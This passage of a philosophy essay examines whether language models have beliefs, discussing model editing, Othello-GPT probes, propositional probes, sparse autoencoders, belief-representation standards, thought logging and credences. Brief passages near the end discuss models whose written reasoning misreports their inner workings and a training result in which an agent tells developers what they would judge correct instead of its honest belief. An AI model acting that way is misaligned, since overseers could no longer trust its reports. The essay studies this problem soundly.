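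An atomist could reply that the model stores the same content twice. But one copy would help only with texts that mention the Space Needle first, and the other only with texts that mention Seattle first, much as a telephone directory helps only people who already have the name. The edited copy therefore seems closer to a rule for getting from "Space Needle" to "Seattle" than to a belief that the model can use whenever either is mentioned.

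The item also contains too much to be a single belief, and is more like one of Colin McGinn's bundles. The key depends on the subject, not the question, so the same value has to supply everything the layer contributes about the Space Needle, including what kind of thing it is. For this reason, Meng and colleagues chose each new value so that the model would still complete "Space Needle is a" much as before. A successful edit also does not show that the fact was stored in that layer before the edit, since they suspect that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

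Goldstein and Levinstein describe later work, from 2025, in which Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, gets from a question to an answer. The model sometimes answered by combining facts it had stored separately, as a person would when using the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas to work out the capital of the state containing Dallas. This is better evidence for core beliefs than the edits are, because the stored facts work together in an inference. However, the intermediate step may represent only the concept of Texas, with no active item meaning that Dallas is in Texas.

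The same research found that many of the same internal features became active whether a concept was expressed in English, French or Chinese. Chalmers had complained that edits seemed to affect words instead of concepts, so that "cheese" and "fromage" had to be edited separately. The newer results suggest that this is not true of everything inside a model.

### Changing one disc on a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to her own colour. The model, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3" from 20 million games of random legal play, without the rules or a picture of the board. In new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the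 time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Another version, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, did almost as well, so the model had not simply memorised the games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to identify whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares. Probes with one extra layer were wrong about as few as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent when applied to an untrained network.

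A probe's success does not show that the model represents the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the position from it. So Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and checked which moves the model then predicted. On 1,000 positions from legal games, the new predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors about which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The method worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce.

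The experimenters could thus change one disc while leaving the other 63 squares alone, which suggests a separate item for each square. The probes use the same 512 numbers for every square, so these items are not in separate places. We can treat the 512 numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with 512 dimensions. Changing a disc moves the point in a certain direction, while the point's position represents the entire board. An atomist can count each direction as a vehicle, because her view does not require vehicles to be in different places. But these results do not show a vehicle for the fact that black has more discs than white, which follows from all the squares together.

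Even the contents of single squares may differ from the most natural description of them. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg studied the same model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) and found that linear probes work well after all if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black. The model then has a vehicle for something like "the disc on E6 is mine". That the disc is black follows from this and from whose turn it is, so an atomist would have to treat the belief that it is black as tacit.

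Li and colleagues also had to change the disc in several layers, because later layers partly reversed the change. They explain that these layers still had access to information from earlier moves. An atomist therefore cannot assume that changing one vehicle of a belief removes the belief.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models. They report accuracies of up to 99 per cent and found that the models learned similar features of the board. There is also evidence that Othello-GPT relies partly on a collection of rules of thumb alongside its model of the board. A holist would therefore be cautious about ascribing to it beliefs about the whole position, since the rules may together fit a single board in most games but not in others.

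Results for ordinary text are less clear. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports tests in which a text describes putting objects into boxes and then moving them around. Probing showed that Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, does not encode the contents of all the boxes in its activations at the final token. This is compatible with content holism, which does not require the holist's map to be in one place. The information about different boxes could be spread across activations at earlier points in the text until the model uses it.

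A result about geography is closer to David Lewis's example. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes can recover a place's location from the activations that Llama-2 models produce for its name. Someone could use the activations for two places to work out which is further east, although neither set has that comparison as its content. This is more like a list of coordinates than a map on paper, because the model produces each location only when it processes the name.

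### Reading whole propositions

Board squares are easy to probe because their number is fixed. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes an earlier attempt to read propositions from models that had processed short texts, for example about which beaker held which coloured liquid. Chalmers notes that standard probes must be trained separately for each proposition and don't account for how its parts combine. Ten names and ten countries make a hundred propositions about who lives where, so the standard method would need a hundred probes.

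Chalmers describes a more efficient method that Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt developed in 2024. One probe finds names such as "Greg" in the activations, and another finds countries such as "Italy". When a text connects Greg with Italy, the activations for the two words have similar values in a part of the activation space called the *binding subspace*. A third probe uses this similarity to match names with countries. A *propositional probe* then combines the results into "Greg lives in Italy".

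Of the three methods, this one comes closest to finding a vehicle with exactly the ascribed content. The parts recur in different propositions, as Fodor thought the parts of inner sentences do, and the binding distinguishes Greg's living in Italy from Laura's living there. But the probes detect only a name, a country and a link between them. If every country in the texts is somewhere a person lives, the same evidence would fit a vehicle that merely associates Greg with Italy. The propositions also come from a text the model has just read. They are short-lived, like the object files in human working memory, and we can learn little from them about how the model stores what it learned in training.

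More recent tools do not need a list of propositions in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Chalmers discusses one with 34 million units, of which only about a hundred are active at a time. One unit is active when text or pictures concern the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activity makes the model talk about the bridge obsessively. Most of the interpretable units seem to stand for concepts. Having a belief requires combining concepts, and Chalmers thinks there could not be a separate unit for every proposition.

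According to Goldstein and Levinstein, *activation oracles* are language models trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in English. They can handle cases very unlike those in their training, and researchers have used them to uncover misalignment (unwanted goals or behaviour) that further training had introduced into a model.

These translations are not evidence of inner sentences, because a person can also describe a map in English, and her description will consist of separate sentences even though the map does not. Atomists would need a further experiment that changes the activations so that one sentence disappears from the translation and everything else stays the same.

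### Standards for a representation of belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what researchers would have to find in a language model before they could sensibly say that it represents something as *true*. They have in mind some internal mark that the model gives to sentences it treats as true, fully or to some degree, and then uses in generating text. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

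| Standard | What it requires | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | Other properties often go with truth, such as being widely believed |
| Coherence | The marks agree across rewordings and logical combinations | Some probes fail when a sentence contains "not" |
| Uniformity | The same kind of mark works for every subject | Even closely related kinds of sentence may have different marks |
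| Use | The model relies on the marks to produce its output | Nobody fully understands how a model produces its output |

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the danger of relying on accuracy alone with a probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained to tell true sentences from false ones. The probe was right more than 80 per cent of the time on a set of common facts. But it had evidently picked up something other than truth, because its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", even if they first trained it on other sentences containing "not".

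None of the standards requires a stored vehicle for each belief. Coherence applies to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", which a model may never have processed before. The model could mark this sentence as true on reading it, without having stored it. Such a mark would serve the same function as the belief box, but would not settle whether any sentences were stored there beforehand.

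Holists can readily accept accuracy and coherence, since degrees of confidence that come from a single probability measure automatically fit together.

Holists will find it harder to accept uniformity, the requirement that a model represent truth in the same way across subjects. Suppose one model represents truth in the same way for claims about cities and claims about numbers, and another represents it in two different ways but gives the same answers and acts the same. A holist would have little reason to deny that the second model has the same beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity goes against the spirit of theories on which belief needs no inner representation. They defend it on practical grounds, because if a probe works only on subjects where we already know the answers, we cannot use it to learn what a model believes about anything else.

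Nearly everyone agrees that beliefs should guide what a system does, so the standard of use is neutral in principle. The usual test of it is less neutral because it assumes that an experimenter can change one belief at a time. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model choosing what to take out in the rain picks an umbrella over a newspaper. An experimenter then alters the model's internal mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry", and if the model now picks the newspaper, it was probably using that mark. A holist would ask what else had changed, such as whether the model still expected people under umbrellas to have dry hair.

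### A log of everything a system thinks

Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term goal. A thought-logging system would take a complete description of an AI system's workings, and perhaps of its surroundings, and produce a running list of what the AI system believes, wants and expects. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

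A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining *or* that the café is open, and any other sentence could follow the "or". Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments or only the most important attitudes, or letting people search for the attitudes they want to know about.

Atomists might prefer to log core beliefs, which would make the list finite. Holists have no core beliefs to list, but they can describe the whole belief state instead. The woman who heard rain on her roof has 32 beliefs about the rain, the trams and the café, and a table of the three worlds she leaves open captures all of them. A log could record a system's whole state in a similarly compact form, and anyone could use it to work out whether the system believes a particular proposition. This is compatible with Chalmers's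 project, since he allows a log to contain map-like representations and says that the project does not require a language of thought.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but Chalmers warns that this reasoning is often an inaccurate or incomplete record of what happens inside them, so a log written by the system itself might be unreliable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that better training may not be enough to fix this. The paper treats an agent's beliefs as one causal model of the world, which suits holism. In its example, an agent reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind and has to say whether the sun was shining, which its developers cannot check. An honest agent gives its own best guess, but another agent might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be correct.

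If the developers make no mistakes during training, both agents earn the same rewards, although they may answer differently later. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. The two agents could have the same beliefs about the sunshine. A holist who wants to know what a system believes therefore has to consider both what it says and what it is trying to achieve by saying it.

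*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises a deeper problem. If a system's attitudes are whatever makes best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may do so equally well. There would then be no unique log to discover, and a thought-logging system's output would depend on its designers' choices. In the earlier example, Piotr's use of umbrellas makes sense both if he wants to stay dry and if he wants to get wet and thinks umbrellas will make him wet.

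How much this matters depends on how the possible logs differ. Two logs might list different sentences that rule out the same possible worlds. A holist would call them two descriptions of one state, but an atomist has to say that at most one of them records what the system really stored. It would be much worse if one log listed the goal of helping users and another listed the goal of deceiving them. To rule out such logs, Chalmers can use the system's behaviour, its internal workings and what its states carry information about. Whether this always leaves only one interpretation is still an open question.

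### Whether these systems believe anything

Some sceptics argue that language models cannot have beliefs because they learn only to predict words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument confuses what training rewards with how a model obtains the reward. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and people came to have many true beliefs, which helped them reproduce. Representing the world may likewise help a model predict the next word in a physics textbook.

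Goldstein and Levinstein consider several theories of what makes an inner state represent something and conclude that language models satisfy the main conditions of each. They do not think this settles whether models have beliefs, since beliefs must also combine with desires to produce action. Interpretationists ascribe whatever beliefs and desires best explain behaviour, so they need to find reasonably stable goals, but a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer.

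One reply is that each conversation involves a different agent, with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. Chalmers compares the unstable cases to people whom Eric Schwitzgebel describes as in between believing something and not believing it. A holist could also say that a model has different belief states for different situations, as Elga and Rayo's access tables allow, as long as the table did not need a new entry for every wording.

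Agents that write software give interpretationists more evidence of belief. They divide a task into steps, test their own code and change their plans when something fails, and it is natural to explain this behavior by what they believe about the code. Goldstein and Levinstein still see complications, because users supply these agents' goals and many agents start each session with no memory of the last one. They think representationalists will find it easier to settle whether such systems have beliefs, because researchers can keep investigating what a model's inner states do.

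In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reach a more confident verdict about *language agents*, which combine a language model with files of memories and plans. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville. The program records each agent's observations as English sentences, selects the ones that seem relevant and gives them to the language model, which plans the agent's day. One agent, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town and asked what activities they would like.

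Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that such an agent believes something when its memory contains a sentence with that content, and that its language of thought is English. They conclude that it has beliefs on interpretationist, representationalist and most dispositionalist theories. It may be only a borderline case on Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism, which includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. It might also lack beliefs if having them requires being organised like a human mind.

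The memory file is the nearest thing anyone has built to a belief box, and a programmer can delete one sentence from it. But an agent planning a party acts as though guests need to know the date, even if nobody has written this in its memory. That belief comes from the language model, and research on editing and probing has not found a separate vehicle there for each belief of this kind. A sentence in the file may also have no effect for days because the program never selects it, and we might hesitate to say that an agent believes something that never affects what it says or does. Even for such an agent, then, a sentence in the box seems neither necessary nor quite sufficient for belief.

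Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini connect the question of whether AI systems have beliefs and desires to moral status. On one popular theory, someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, so an agent with desires could be better or worse off. On another, knowledge is good in itself, and an agent with beliefs might have knowledge. They think uncertainty about whether AI systems have wellbeing should change how we treat them, though they do not claim to have proved that any system has it.

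### Output probabilities and credences

A language model calculates a probability for every token, but these probabilities concern which token comes next and are not necessarily the model's credences in what the text says. After "The tram is", a model might give "late" a probability of 0.3 and divide the rest among "here", "red", "delayed" and thousands of others. This doesn't mean that it is 30 per cent confident that the tram is late. In a children's story about a flying tram, it might give "flying" a high probability without being at all confident that any tram can fly.

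Researchers can try to measure a model's credence that the tram is late by asking whether it is and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", by asking for a percentage, or by asking many times and counting the answers. These methods can give different results. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, in *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models* (2024), argue that scientists who ascribe credences to models on such evidence mean it literally. They consider it plausible that models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also warn that even if models do have credences, scientists' ascriptions could be generally false because the methods might not measure those credences.

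Economists can pay people in a way that rewards honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster who announces a probability of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the tram is late and 1 − x² dollars if it is not. If her credence that it is late is p, her expected payment is 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)². This is highest when x equals p, that is, when she announces her real credence. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the method does not work for language models, which cannot receive the money and may not want it.

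Goldstein and Levinstein report that Adam Shai and colleagues trained models on sequences from an artificial source. The source had hidden states that affected what it produced but never appeared in the sequences. The models' activations came to represent how likely each hidden state was, given the sequence so far.

Such credences can differ from output probabilities. Suppose a source will next produce "late" twice if it is in state A, and "late" and then "punctual" if it is in state B. A network that gives A a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.1 will both assign a probability of 1 to "late" as the next word. Their output probabilities are the same, but they have different credences about the source's state and about the word after next. Shai and colleagues found that activations carried information about the future beyond the next token.

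Their result is the clearest example so far of what holists about credence have in mind. With three hidden states, the activations can represent the model's credences as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. The point's position fixes the model's credence in every proposition about which state the source is in. Moving the point towards one corner lowers the credence in at least one of the other two states, so an experimenter cannot change one of the three credences on its own. These sources were simple and artificial, however, and a model trained on millions of documents that mention trams may not represent its confidence about trams in such a simple way.
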